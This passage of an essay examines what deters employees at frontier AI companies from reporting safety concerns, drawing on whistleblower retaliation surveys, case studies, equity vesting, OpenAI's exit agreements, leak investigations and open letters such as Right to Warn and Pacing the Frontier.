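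A lack of delays is harder to interpret. Suppose an effective team would find good reason to delay one launch in ten. It would get through five launches without a delay 59 per cent of the time, but through 20 only 12 per cent of the time. Five launches without a delay are therefore only weak evidence of a problem, but 20 are a reason for suspicion. Even then, an excellent team might have avoided delays by getting problems fixed months earlier, but it should be able to show what the company changed at its request. A company could also stage a short delay over something trivial. Outsiders seldom have the records to check any of this.

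### Whether safety-minded people should stay in AI companies

Some people who work on safety at frontier AI companies believe that the race to build more powerful systems is dangerous, and many of their friends outside think they should leave. Those who stay hope for influence. They can develop safer training methods and persuade the company to use them, and they may be present when a senior manager makes an important decision. If they left, someone less worried would probably take the job. Colleagues who work to make models more powerful may also take the risks more seriously if they have lunch every day with someone who worries about them.

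Employees who stay also learn things that outsiders can't. Even an employee with no influence today can record who knew about a problem, and can later recognise a serious danger and warn the public or a regulator.

Critics of staying reply that employing respected safety researchers makes a company look responsible, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers and resist stricter rules. A researcher's presence can then do harm even if her work is good, just as Thomson's sympathetic colleague helped keep protesters away from policymakers. It is hard to say how much credibility any one person lends. If all the safety researchers resigned together, it would certainly attract attention, but the company could describe some of its other work on controlling models as safety research and carry on.

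Another worry is that employees will censor themselves. Companies commonly control who speaks to journalists, and a researcher who embarrasses her employer may lose permission to give interviews or find senior managers less willing to listen to her. She may therefore talk about promising research without saying that she thinks the AI race is reckless. Even if each interview is accurate, listeners may come away thinking that experts are fairly relaxed about the risks. However, interview rules are weak evidence of how a company makes safety decisions, because large companies in every industry have them and a different department usually enforces them.

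One objection to planning to warn people later is that Thomson's officials had similar hopes. An employee who waits for unmistakable proof of danger may wait until the company has committed too much money to turn back. Her promise to speak eventually is more reliable if she has decided what would make her do it. Before taking the job, she could list the events that would lead her to object publicly or resign, such as the company releasing a model over the safety team's objection, and give the list to a friend outside the company. If one of those events happened, she would then find it harder to tell herself that the next one would matter more.

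Some people think employees should stay but say openly that they would prefer all the companies to slow down together. An employee who says this lends her company less credibility and gives outsiders more reason to believe that she stays for safety rather than the salary. Others think a memo to colleagues would achieve more and annoy management less. The better choice probably depends on the job. Someone improving a test that the company uses to decide on launches has a good reason to protect her influence. Protecting influence is harder to justify when it has not changed a decision in three years, especially if much of the job is reassuring outsiders.

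## What happens to people who persist

After the launch, the engineer could let the matter drop, as many people do. *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* describes two surveys in which between two-fifths and half of those who reported wrongdoing stopped after their first report, either because somebody dealt with the problem or because they gave up.

Suppose she writes again instead. Her manager takes her for coffee and tells her, kindly, that the executive has considered her point and that repeating it makes her look as if she doesn't trust her colleagues. After a third message, she is not invited to the next launch meeting. In May her manager asks her to explain the tone of a message in the team's chat, and in June her review calls her difficult to work with. She decides she needs proof, so she copies the log file and sends it to a board member. The company dismisses her for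 breaking its rule against sending test data outside the safety team.

### From the message to the messenger

This sequence can happen without anyone planning it. Her manager thinks the question is settled, and a quiet word is the easiest way to close it. Her third message contains nothing new about the test, but he sees from it that she won't accept the answer, so he starts to think about her conduct. Some employers go further. The Government Accountability Project (2018), an American group that defends whistleblowers, devoted a report to government bodies that respond to a disclosure by investigating the employee who made it.

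The mildest forms of retaliation seem to be the most common. The US Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) describes a survey of more than 40,000 federal employees in 2010. About 400 of them said that managers had punished or threatened them in the previous year for reporting something. They had experienced, among other things:

| Form of reprisal | Share who experienced it |
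|---|---|
| Colleagues or managers shunned them | 63.5% |
| Verbal harassment or intimidation | 54.3% |
| A poor performance appraisal | 50.3% |
| Less desirable or less important duties | 45.9% |
| Denial of a promotion | 38.9% |
| Dismissal | 8.9% |

These percentages don't show what came first. They probably also understate dismissals, because the survey went only to current employees. Anyone who ticked the last row must have got their job back or found another government job. According to the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2023), retaliation usually begins within three weeks of a report and continues for a year or more.

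Persisting can also add a personal grievance to a safety concern. If the engineer objects to her June review, a busy personnel department may treat the whole thing as a quarrel with her boss. *Clean as a whistle* (Brown, 2019) reports on a survey of 17,778 people in 46 Australian and New Zealand organisations. Managers and compliance staff thought the person reporting had been treated badly in 34 per cent of the cases they described, but in 54 per cent of those that mixed wrongdoing with a personal grievance. An earlier dispute with the employer was not a major risk in itself, which suggests that much depends on how the organisation handles a mixed complaint.

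### Broken rules as grounds for dismissal

Employers often fire a critic for breaking a rule while gathering or sharing evidence. Few people will believe her without evidence, and it usually sits in files that her employer owns and restricts. If her boss won't listen, she also has to show it to someone else, so she is likely to break more rules the harder she tries to convince people.

Some of those rules have a good purpose. In one case before the Merit Systems Protection Board, a doctor who thought veterans were getting poor treatment gave their medical records to members of Congress and to people outside government. The Board held that the law protected his disclosures to Congress but not the others. An AI company may likewise have sound reasons to restrict a file that describes how well its model can break into computer networks.

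The stated reason for firing someone can also be a pretext. Alford's *Whistleblowers* (2001) describes the case of Jennifer Long, who testified to Congress about abuses at her employer, the Internal Revenue Service. According to Brian Martin's review of the book, the chairman of the Senate committee warned the agency not to retaliate, but her office spent a year documenting 33 alleged shortcomings, including a failure to write neatly in her appointment book, and then fired her. Few employees could pass that much scrutiny. If someone has a one in five chance of breaking some minor rule in any month, a manager who watches for a year has a 93 per cent chance of catching at least one breach.

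Often both explanations are partly true. The engineer did break the rule, and the company may have been glad that she did. A useful test is whether the company would have dismissed a colleague who broke the same rule but had never complained.

When a company says it dismissed an employee for sharing restricted files and not for complaining, the best evidence of its real reason is how it treated comparable breaches. Suppose an outsider initially thinks the two reasons are equally likely, and that a company looking for an excuse to dismiss her would use the breach 90 per cent of the time. If the company dismisses only 5 per cent of other people who share restricted files, the chance that it acted because of her complaint rises to about 95 per cent. If it dismisses 90 per cent of them, the chance stays at 50 per cent. The breaches have to be similar, since sending a file to a director is different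 from sending it to a competitor. How the company discovered the breach also matters, because if it searched her email in response to her complaint, it may have missed many colleagues who did the same thing.

A dismissal in the week after a report does little to show retaliation if the breach consisted of sending the evidence, because the report, the breach and the dismissal would fall close together whether the company was punishing the report or the breach. It is more useful to know when the criticism of the employee began. Five good reviews followed by a bad one after her first message would count against the company, but a written warning from the previous year would support its account.

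Written reasons for a dismissal are most useful if the employer recorded them before expecting a dispute. An employer that first cites data security and later cites poor performance may be making up its reasons after the fact. But a company with good lawyers can document a justification for almost any dismissal, and a fair dismissal may go unrecorded because a manager handled it badly. The Merit Systems Protection Board lists possible reasons why employees perceive retaliation, including actual retaliation, poor explanations by managers, and differences between employees' definition of retaliation and the legal one.

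Finally, the outcome depends on who decides the case. Sally McDow headed a compliance division at a large Australian energy company and reported that managers had asked her to falsify audit findings. By her account in *Clean as a whistle*, people implicated in the cover-up received important roles in the investigation, and a relative of one of them reviewed some of the technical issues. Outside experts later confirmed most of her allegations. The company dismissed her and settled her reprisal claim after 18 months. An independent decision-maker would have been better, but even an independent person does little good if they rely on the accused manager's summary.

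### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what happened to people who persisted, to help governments design an office that would receive tips about AI companies. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, and spent 90 minutes to three hours researching each, mainly from interviews and press reports. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy.

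| What they found | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| The whistleblower worked for the organisation | At least 90% |
| The whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |
| Someone retaliated | 57–67% |
| Whistleblowing harmed their career | 43–57% |
| It made little or no difference to their career | 23–40% |
| It helped their career | 17–30% |

Fear of retaliation was a deterrent in 43 to 83 per cent of cases, and doubt that anyone would act in 40 to 83 per cent. These are ranges because the record has gaps. The lower figures are what we get if the deterrent was absent in every unclear case, and the upper figures if it was present. Excluding unclear cases, each deterrent applied in about seven in ten. These people spoke up anyway, so neither deterrent always keeps people silent.

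At least 87 per cent seemed to have a moral motive, and at least a third also had a grudge. A critic's complaint may therefore be valid even if her employer is right that she has a grudge.

Half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside their organisation, but at least 83 per cent made their last report to an outsider. This fits with many people going outside only after their organisation fails to act, though it could also mean that cases become famous only when an outsider is involved.

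### Why surveys give such different rates

Near and Miceli, who had modelled whistleblowing as a sequence of decisions, were among the first to question how common retaliation is. In *Whistle-Blowing* (1996), they asked whether it was a myth that most whistleblowers suffer for what they do. They had studied ordinary employees rather than famous whistleblowers. *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985) used questionnaires completed by nearly 8,600 randomly selected employees of 15 organisations. *Whistle-blowers face retaliation* reports a survey, co-authored by Miceli, of 490 internal auditors who had reported misconduct.

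Later surveys have produced much higher rates than the one of auditors:

| Survey | People who reported something | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Whistle-blowers face retaliation* | Internal auditors | Retaliation | About 8% |
| Merit Systems Protection Board, 2010 | US federal employees whose identity came out | Actual reprisal | 21.6% |
| Merit Systems Protection Board, 2010 | The same employees | Reprisal or a threat of it | 36.2% |
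| Brown | Staff of 46 organisations | Bad treatment by managers or colleagues | 42% |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative | Employees in 42 countries | Retaliation, as they perceived it | 46% |
| Brown | Staff of 46 organisations | Any informal harm, including stress | 81.6% |

Auditors are paid to find fault, so colleagues may resent them less for doing it. The federal figures exclude employees whose names stayed secret, who made up 57.5 per cent of those who reported. If none of them suffered reprisals or threats, the rate among everyone who reported was about 15 per cent rather than 36 per cent. Brown's highest figure includes stress that an employee might feel even if everybody treated her well.

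These surveys also do not show that retaliation has become much more common. The CFA Institute cites a 2011 survey of American workers in which 22 per cent of those who reported wrongdoing said they had experienced retaliation. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's 46 per cent is the median across 42 countries, and the organisation has recently changed its questions.

Managers and compliance staff in Brown's survey, who had less reason to complain, still saw bad treatment in a third of cases. Employees may mistake an ordinary bad review for punishment, but such mistakes can't explain all the reports of punishment.

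### Alford's interviews

Alford found much worse outcomes. He went to whistleblowers' support groups and interviewed several dozen whistleblowers at length. Nearly all had lost something important, such as their career, their house or their marriage, and most said they would not do it again. Winning didn't necessarily help. Frank Whitbread, a chemist at a state environmental agency, told a state senator that the agency had failed to test well water near places where hazardous material had been dumped. The agency fired him. The civil service commission made the agency take him back, but the agency gave him no work and put him in an office that had been a janitor's closet.

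In *Whistle-Blowers*, an article based on these interviews, Alford argued that an organisation feels deeply threatened by members who follow their own conscience, and sacrifices them to protect itself.

The interviews are good evidence of how badly things can go, including harms that a questionnaire would miss, such as losing faith in other people. But people whose bosses thanked them and fixed the problem would have little reason to join a support group, so the interviews can't reliably be used to estimate how often this happens. Martin objected that Alford had also left out several kinds of whistleblower, including people with dubious claims, people who reported anonymously, and experienced campaigners who knew what to expect and prepared for it.

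### The people missing from the evidence

Most concerns never become public cases. In the larger of the two surveys in *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector*, 97 per cent of whistleblowers made their first report only to people inside the organisation, compared with half of the famous whistleblowers. Fewer than 2 per cent ever told a journalist or a member of parliament. When journalists were told, they were on average the ninth to hear.

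A made-up example shows how far this can distort the picture. Suppose 1,000 employees raise a concern:

| What happens | Employees | Share punished | Number punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody settles it quietly | 800 | 5% | 40 |
| The employee persists inside | 180 | 40% | 72 |
| The employee goes public | 20 | 70% | 14 |

The employer punishes 126 of the 1,000, or about 13 per cent. A researcher who studies only those who went public will find a rate of 70 per cent. One who surveys current staff will miss anyone who has left. If half of those punished have left, 63 of the remaining 937 will report retaliation, or about 7 per cent. The engineer is deciding whether to send another message, so she needs the 40 per cent in the middle row, which neither method would find.

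Retaliation rates also leave out people who never spoke up. If another 200 employees kept quiet because they correctly expected punishment, speaking up would have been dangerous for 326 people out of 1,200, or 27 per cent. A low rate of retaliation among those who report can therefore mean that an organisation is safe, or that its staff can tell when reporting is dangerous and stay quiet.

Beri and Baker acknowledged that their lists favour famous and successful whistleblowers, and tried to record information about colleagues who had stayed silent. Brown's survey included some people who had left the organisation where they reported, because it let them describe a report at a previous employer. About a quarter of those who had reported did so. But the organisations he surveyed had mostly volunteered because they already took whistleblowing seriously, so their staff may have fared better than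 most.

### When speaking up is rewarded

Dennis Gentilin was a junior member of the currency options desk at National Australia Bank when he told a senior manager that colleagues were misreporting trades. The manager did nothing. About a year later Gentilin tried again, and this time the manager had to act. The losses came to $360 million. Gentilin stayed at the bank for another 12 years with his managers' support, and its chairman wrote the foreword to his book on ethical failures. He told Brown's team that luck had helped, because everyone connected with the misconduct had resigned or lost their job and he never had to face them.

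Both rewards like this and ruin are unusual. Of the federal employees identified as whistleblowers in 2010, 44 per cent said nothing had happened to them and 7 per cent said management had given them credit. Some of the people whose careers improved in Beri and Baker's study are also odd models for an employee. Erin Brockovich, for example, did not work for the company she exposed and received $2.5 million from the settlement.

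Managers treat critics worse for accusing senior managers than for accusing ordinary employees. On Brown's five-point scale, where 3 meant neither good nor bad treatment, managers' treatment of people who reported ordinary employees averaged above 3, while their treatment of those who reported senior managers averaged below 2.5. Critics were treated better when their names were kept confidential and, by their own accounts, when other people reported the same thing. People whose jobs included reporting problems also had less trouble from colleagues. This fits Burris's finding that supervisors prefer employees who support existing practices to those who challenge them.

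*Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* found that people were also at much greater risk of mistreatment when an investigation did not substantiate their report. Some of those reports were presumably careless, and some investigators may have been quicker to reject reports from people they disliked. Either way, the engineer is at risk, because her warning implicates the head of the launch and even a fair new test would probably show that the model was fine.

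### What colleagues learn from one dismissal

The engineer's dismissal affects everyone who hears about it. A colleague might think his own report would have a 10 per cent chance of changing something and a 10 per cent chance of bringing retaliation. If he values the change at 100 and avoiding retaliation at 80, as she did, his expected gain is 10 and his expected loss is 8, so he speaks up. If her dismissal makes him raise the risk of retaliation to 15 per cent, his expected loss rises to 12 and he keeps quiet. If 30 colleagues react this way, and each would otherwise have reported a problem every three years, the company loses ten warnings a year.

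Colleagues also notice whether anyone repeated the test. Federal employees told the Merit Systems Protection Board that they cared more about whether their agency would act on a report than about any unpleasant consequences for themselves. A colleague who sees the company dismiss the engineer and ignore the test learns that reporting is dangerous and futile.

Even a justified dismissal can discourage other employees from raising concerns. They know that their colleague complained and is now gone, but they haven't seen her personnel file, and the company may be unable to discuss it. When a company treats a critic well, other employees often don't see it. National Australia Bank protected Gentilin partly by never naming him publicly, and an employer that keeps a critic's identity completely secret can't also hold her up as an example.

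There is some evidence that people draw these lessons. David Mayer's research, described in the University of Michigan's *Blowing the whistle on bad behavior takes more than guts*, found that supervisors and co-workers strongly influence whether an employee speaks up, contrary to the common belief that speaking up is mainly a matter of character. In the 2011 survey cited by the CFA Institute, 46 per cent of those who saw wrongdoing and did not report it gave fear of retaliation as a reason. The Merit Systems Protection Board, in a report quoted by Whistleblower Network News, wrote that employees are less likely to believe they can safely disclose wrongdoing if they think they have seen others suffer for doing so. The share of federal employees who perceived reprisals for whistleblowing rose from 8.1 per cent in 2010 to 14.3 per cent in 2016.

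However, the effect is hard to find by comparing whole countries. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey*, India had the highest rates of both retaliation (74 per cent) and reporting (82 per cent). The organisation has previously found that the two tend to rise together. Perhaps employees who report more also raise more of the complaints that managers hate, or perhaps people in some countries are more likely to answer yes to survey questions.

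A better test would compare how often members of similar teams reported problems before and after one of the teams saw a colleague punished. It would have to exclude the punished colleague's own reports, because a team that lost its most frequent critic would report fewer problems even if nobody else had changed.

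## What deters safety reports in AI companies

An engineer at a frontier AI company has the same reasons to keep quiet as an accountant or a nurse, and a few more specific to the industry. Much of her pay may be in shares she can't sell yet. The evidence for her concern is often a trade secret, few other companies do the same work, and the harm she fears may be uncertain and involve no illegal conduct.

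### Shares that staff cannot sell yet

Frontier AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, or in similar units that entitle them to some of the company's profits. A grant usually vests over several years, meaning that the employee earns it in instalments. If the company dismisses her, she loses whatever has not vested. Suppose the engineer joined with a grant worth $2 million that vests evenly over four years. Dismissal would cost her $1.5 million in shares after one year and $500,000 after three. If the shares had tripled in value since she joined, she would lose three times as much.

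Even a small risk of such a loss is expensive. If an employee has $2 million at stake and thinks a safety report has a 5 per cent chance of costing her all of it, the expected cost of reporting is $100,000 (0.05 × $2 million), which is more than most people would pay to have a test repeated.

Owning shares also gives the engineer a reason to report, since a disaster would lower their value, but it is a tiny one by comparison. On the figures used earlier, her warning was worth about $4 million to her employer. If the company is worth $1 trillion, her $2 million stake is 0.0002 per cent of it, and her part of the gain is $8.

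Her colleagues own shares too. If bad publicity took 1 per cent off the company's value, each colleague with $2 million in shares would lose $20,000 on paper, and some would resent her for it.

The financial pressure to stay silent may be strongest shortly before a company goes public. *'Gambling with our lives'* (The Irish Times, 2026, first published in The New York Times) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both planned to do this within a year. Until a company goes public, its staff can usually sell their shares only when it arranges a sale, so someone with a concern has a reason to wait. Afterwards, people whose shares have vested may feel rich enough to speak freely, like the software leader at Nokia who had already made millions of euros, but new recruits will still have most of their shares to lose.

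### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI also used equity to discourage former employees from criticising it. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that its contract for departing staff included a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, she wrote that the promise lasted for life and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which they had already earned.

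Employees had accepted this arrangement when they joined, mostly without noticing. Under their initial paperwork, OpenAI would cancel their units unless they signed a general release within 60 days of leaving. Someone who resigned over a safety concern therefore had two months to choose between keeping the money and being free to explain why they left. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a critical post on the online forum LessWrong, argued that those who signed also became liable, without limit, for later harm to OpenAI's finances or reputation, though this is the critics' interpretation of the contract and not a court's.

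Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked in OpenAI's governance division, left without signing. He put about $2 million at risk, 85 per cent of his family's net worth, according to *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). AIWI is a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies and campaigns for stronger protection for them. The confidentiality terms Kokotajlo had accepted on joining OpenAI still limited what he could say.

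An expected cost of $100,000 understates how bad a 5 per cent risk would be for a family in this position. On AIWI's figures, the family had about $2.35 million in total and would have had about $350,000 left after the loss. If each halving of someone's wealth hurts equally, as economists often assume, a 5 per cent chance of this loss is as bad as losing about $213,000 for certain.

OpenAI backed down after the press coverage. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back vested equity, that the clause should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. The company promised not to cancel vested equity and to release former staff from non-disparagement agreements that bound only one side. *OpenAI Fallout*, another LessWrong post, questioned whether everyone had received the letter releasing them. AIWI repeats a LessWrong count that only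 five of the more than 500 former employees bound by the agreements had publicly confirmed their release. Many others may have been released without announcing it.

OpenAI never carried out the threat, but that is not very reassuring, because it had no need to if people signed. The agreements did not stop current employees from warning their managers, but they made a threat to resign less powerful, since employees who left could not easily tell anyone outside why. Colleagues who stayed heard little criticism from former staff and could not tell whether those people were content or bound by the agreements.

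### Trade secrets and the search for leaks

To convince anyone outside her team of a safety problem, an engineer has to describe the model, the test and the training, all of which a competitor would want to know. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" (quoted in Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

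The letter contained few details. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine, Bing, without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. The signatories might have had little to reveal, or their contracts might have prevented them from revealing it. Readers could not tell which, and that uncertainty helps a company when its critics are right.

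However, secrecy can protect the public as well as the company. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report for the US State Department in which many technical staff privately judged their companies' security too weak to stop a sophisticated attacker from stealing a model. Some of the people who most want to discuss dangers therefore also want tighter control of information. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and others have used the same concern to lobby against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

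Companies also look for the people who leak. OpenAI was advertising for an "insider risk investigator" by January 2024, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*. AIWI lists a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a special version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents. The team reportedly used it to compare news stories containing leaked information with records of which employees had seen that information.

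Such a search can quickly reduce the number of suspects. Suppose a news story contains three facts, each known to 100 of a company's 2,000 employees. If knowing one fact made an employee no more likely to know another, about five employees would know the first two facts, and probably only the source would know all three. In practice, people on the same team know many of the same things, so more suspects would remain.

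Anonymous reports inside the company have the same weakness. Only six people had opened the engineer's log file, so a detailed report about it would narrow the suspects to six, and she would be a likelier suspect than the others if she had already asked questions. She can protect herself by leaving out the details, but then the report is less likely to convince anyone.

In September 2026 OpenAI's investigators asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones, as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* recounts. The company then dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, and they deny leaking any. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Another, Jasmine Wang, worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really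 happening, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

Korbak and Wang have a dispute with OpenAI, and Korbak was passing on what others had told him. OpenAI's research leaders denied that the dismissals were about raising concerns, in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said staff argue about safety every day and that the company encourages it. Both accounts could be true if employees argue freely with each other but have become nervous about outsiders.

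Clear rules about what employees may tell outsiders would remove some of this worry, because employees wouldn't have to guess what might get them dismissed. When Anthropic agreed to give the evaluation group METR "employee-like access", it told staff to share information with METR, except in categories such as the design of its models. But that exception is large enough to cover some safety concerns. The three OpenAI researchers, for example, had warned inside their company about new model designs that could be harder to understand or control.

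### Few employers and close rivals

Someone who specialises in testing the most advanced AI models has perhaps five other large employers to apply to if she loses her job, whereas an accountant has thousands. Many of the staff at those five companies know each other. If each company would normally give her a one in two chance of a job, she would have a 97 per cent chance of at least one offer. If a reputation as a troublemaker cut each chance to one in ten, that figure would fall to 41 per cent, or lower if the companies consulted the same people about her.

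Raising safety concerns can also damage an employee's reputation, even if she keeps her job. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, told The New York Times that AI workers had long been scared of seeming too alarmist or extreme.

Speaking up does not always end a career in AI. AIWI has published case studies of six named people who raised concerns at AI and technology companies. Three of them founded organisations that work to hold AI companies to account, and Shane Jones still works at Microsoft, whose image generator he criticised. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases but remains unemployed. Six well-known cases can't show what usually happens, and people with unusual skills or publicity may find it easier to start again.

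Competition can also persuade an employee that reporting would do harm. If she thinks her company is more careful than its rivals, she may fear that a delay would let a less careful company take the lead. She would then have a moral reason to keep quiet as well as a selfish one. This argument is weak if the delay is a four-day test, but stronger if it is a six-month pause. It is also suspiciously convenient, because staff at every company can use it, even though only one company can be the most careful.

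Managers may feel just as constrained. Two people told The New York Times that AI companies feared breaking competition law if they agreed among themselves to slow down, and Chinese companies could catch up if only American companies slowed down. A manager may therefore agree with an employee who asks for a long pause but think he can't deliver one. The employee may conclude that asking is futile.

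### Dangers that break no law

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. Sayidali and colleagues, including AIWI founder Karl Koch, point out that these laws were little help to the signatories of the Right to Warn letter, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

Releasing a version that nobody had tested, as the engineer's company did, may not break any law either. According to AIWI's summary of a similar case, insiders told journalists in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days and had tested earlier versions instead of the ones it released. AIWI did not ask the companies for their side of the cases it collected.

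Uncertainty makes reporting riskier even for someone with full legal protection. Suppose the engineer raises three separate concerns, each with a one in ten chance of being correct. There is a 73 per cent chance that all three are false alarms. If they are, her manager may stop listening to her, even though she was right to raise each one.

Many employees are also unsure what deserves a report. Roughly half of the respondents to an earlier AIWI survey were not confident they could judge whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. Normally they could ask a knowledgeable friend, but in this industry that friend may work for a competitor, and describing the problem could breach the employee's contract.

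### What AI staff say about speaking up

The State Department's report of March 2024 contains some of the earliest direct evidence. Gladstone AI, the company that wrote it, spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One employee complained that their company was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Perrigo reports that many of those who shared concerns were wondering whether to go public, but expected to lose their influence over important decisions if they did. Thomson had seen officials keep quiet about Vietnam for the same reason.

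The interviews show that these worries existed inside several companies, but not how common they were. The 200 experts included people from outside those companies, and Gladstone chose which comments to publish, without naming the speakers or their employers. People without concerns also had less reason to seek a private conversation.

The Right to Warn letter appeared three months later. AIWI names seven signatories and lists only one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, as a current employee. This fits the idea that people wait until they have left to criticise their employer, though some may have left because they wanted to criticise it. OpenAI replied that rigorous debate was crucial, and it set up an anonymous hotline for staff.

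A hotline only helps people who know about it and trust it. Most of the insiders in AIWI's earlier survey did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy. One employee told AIWI that even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable. Another expected using the official channel to lead to subtle consequences rather than dismissal, which is also what federal employees mostly reported.

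AIWI is an advocacy group, and people who distrust their employer are more likely to talk to it. It has since worked with Coventry University on a new anonymous survey, and the university's ethics board approved the questions. AIWI invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to say what they knew about possible concerns, what stopped people from speaking up, and how their companies responded to concerns they heard. It promised to publish a report, but no results appear to have come out by November 2026.

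Even a well-designed survey of volunteers can mislead if people who have withheld a serious concern respond at a different rate from everyone else. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 eligible people, or 10 per cent, have withheld one. If 6 per cent of that group and 2 per cent of the others respond, the survey's estimate will be 25 per cent. If fear lowers the first group's response rate to 1 per cent, the estimate will be about 5 per cent.

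AIWI also needs to keep outsiders from posing as employees while keeping the survey anonymous. It recruits through selected routes, asks trivial questions that only insiders could answer, and looks for inconsistent patterns in how people fill in the form. Every question is optional, including which company someone works for, so some answers may not be linked to any company. This protects respondents but makes it harder to learn where the problems are.

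*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82 per cent of AI workers surveyed by Movchan Agency had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 per cent mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 per cent mentioned fear of losing equity.

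The reasons fit the deterrents described above, but the 82 per cent is weak evidence about safety reporting. The question covered concerns about a product's capability or accuracy as well as its safety, so someone who doubted a marketing claim would count. "AI workers" is also a much broader group than the staff of frontier companies. The figure is close to the 85 per cent found among working MBA students, so it may mainly show that AI workers resemble other employees.

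More of these employees now seem willing to talk to journalists, at least anonymously. AIWI found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders at frontier AI companies anonymously raised safety concerns through the press. Six were at OpenAI and five at xAI. In November 2026, more than two dozen sources described worries about unreleased models to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Several workers doubted how seriously their managers took safety, according to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*.

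Employees in these cases may go to journalists because they don't trust the channels inside their companies, or they may be arguing openly at work and talking to the press as well. The number of cases also depends on how many journalists are asking, so it is a poor measure of how many concerns never reach anyone.

### Why a thousand people signed a letter

The best evidence against widespread fear is the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed it in July 2026, about 85 times as many as had signed the Right to Warn letter two years earlier. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, according to Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown*.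 Altman endorsed the idea of pacing that September.

Employees became even more outspoken about the general dangers of AI that month, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning about them. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote that there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publicly voiced fears, and some staff urged their executives to pause development.

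But signing this letter was much safer than sending the engineer's report:

| | The engineer's report | The letter |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | One person | More than 1,100 people |
| What she has to reveal | Details of an unreleased model | Nothing confidential |
| Whom it embarrasses | The head of the launch | Nobody in particular |
| Who is asked to act | Her own company, this week | Governments, over a longer period |
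| What senior managers think | They have announced the launch date | Some have signed it themselves |

The large number of signatories alone gives each of them a good deal of protection. If the companies together had been willing to dismiss ten signatories, each would have faced a risk of about 0.9 per cent. For someone with $2 million in shares, the expected cost would have been about $18,000, compared with $100,000 for a report with a 5 per cent risk. Public signatures also encourage more people to sign, as in Granovetter's model, because everyone can see how many have signed.

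The letter also avoided the problem of competition. If every company slows down, nobody has to worry about handing the lead to a rival, so an employee can support a general slowdown while thinking that her own company should not slow down alone. Signing also does little to challenge a chief executive who has already signed.

The two letters are a poor measure of how much fear has declined, because the first criticised the signatories' own employers for silencing them, while the second asked governments to address a problem that the employers acknowledged. A letter criticising one company's treatment of its safety staff might attract far fewer than 1,100 signatures.

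Open letters may take the place of specific reports. By September 2026, some AI workers were joking that they had lost count of how many they had signed. An employee who has signed a warning about the future of humanity may feel that she has done her part, even if a specific problem remains, such as a safety test that nobody has repeated on the release version. But a letter can also show her which colleagues share her concerns, and she could ask some of them to join her in reporting the problem. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced in September 2026, aims to help workers act together to hold their companies to their safety commitments.

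### Measuring what companies fail to hear

Nobody yet knows how many safety reports AI companies lose because of these deterrents. Some employees have withheld concerns and cited their careers, shares or contracts as the reason. The available figures come from volunteers, people who sought out an advocacy group, or broad surveys of AI workers, so they don't show what proportion of concerns goes unreported.

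Surveying a random sample of staff at each company would be a large improvement. Researchers could ask whether people had noticed something in the past year that might cause harm, whether they had told anyone who could act on it, and what happened next. They should measure how many stayed silent only among those who had noticed a problem.

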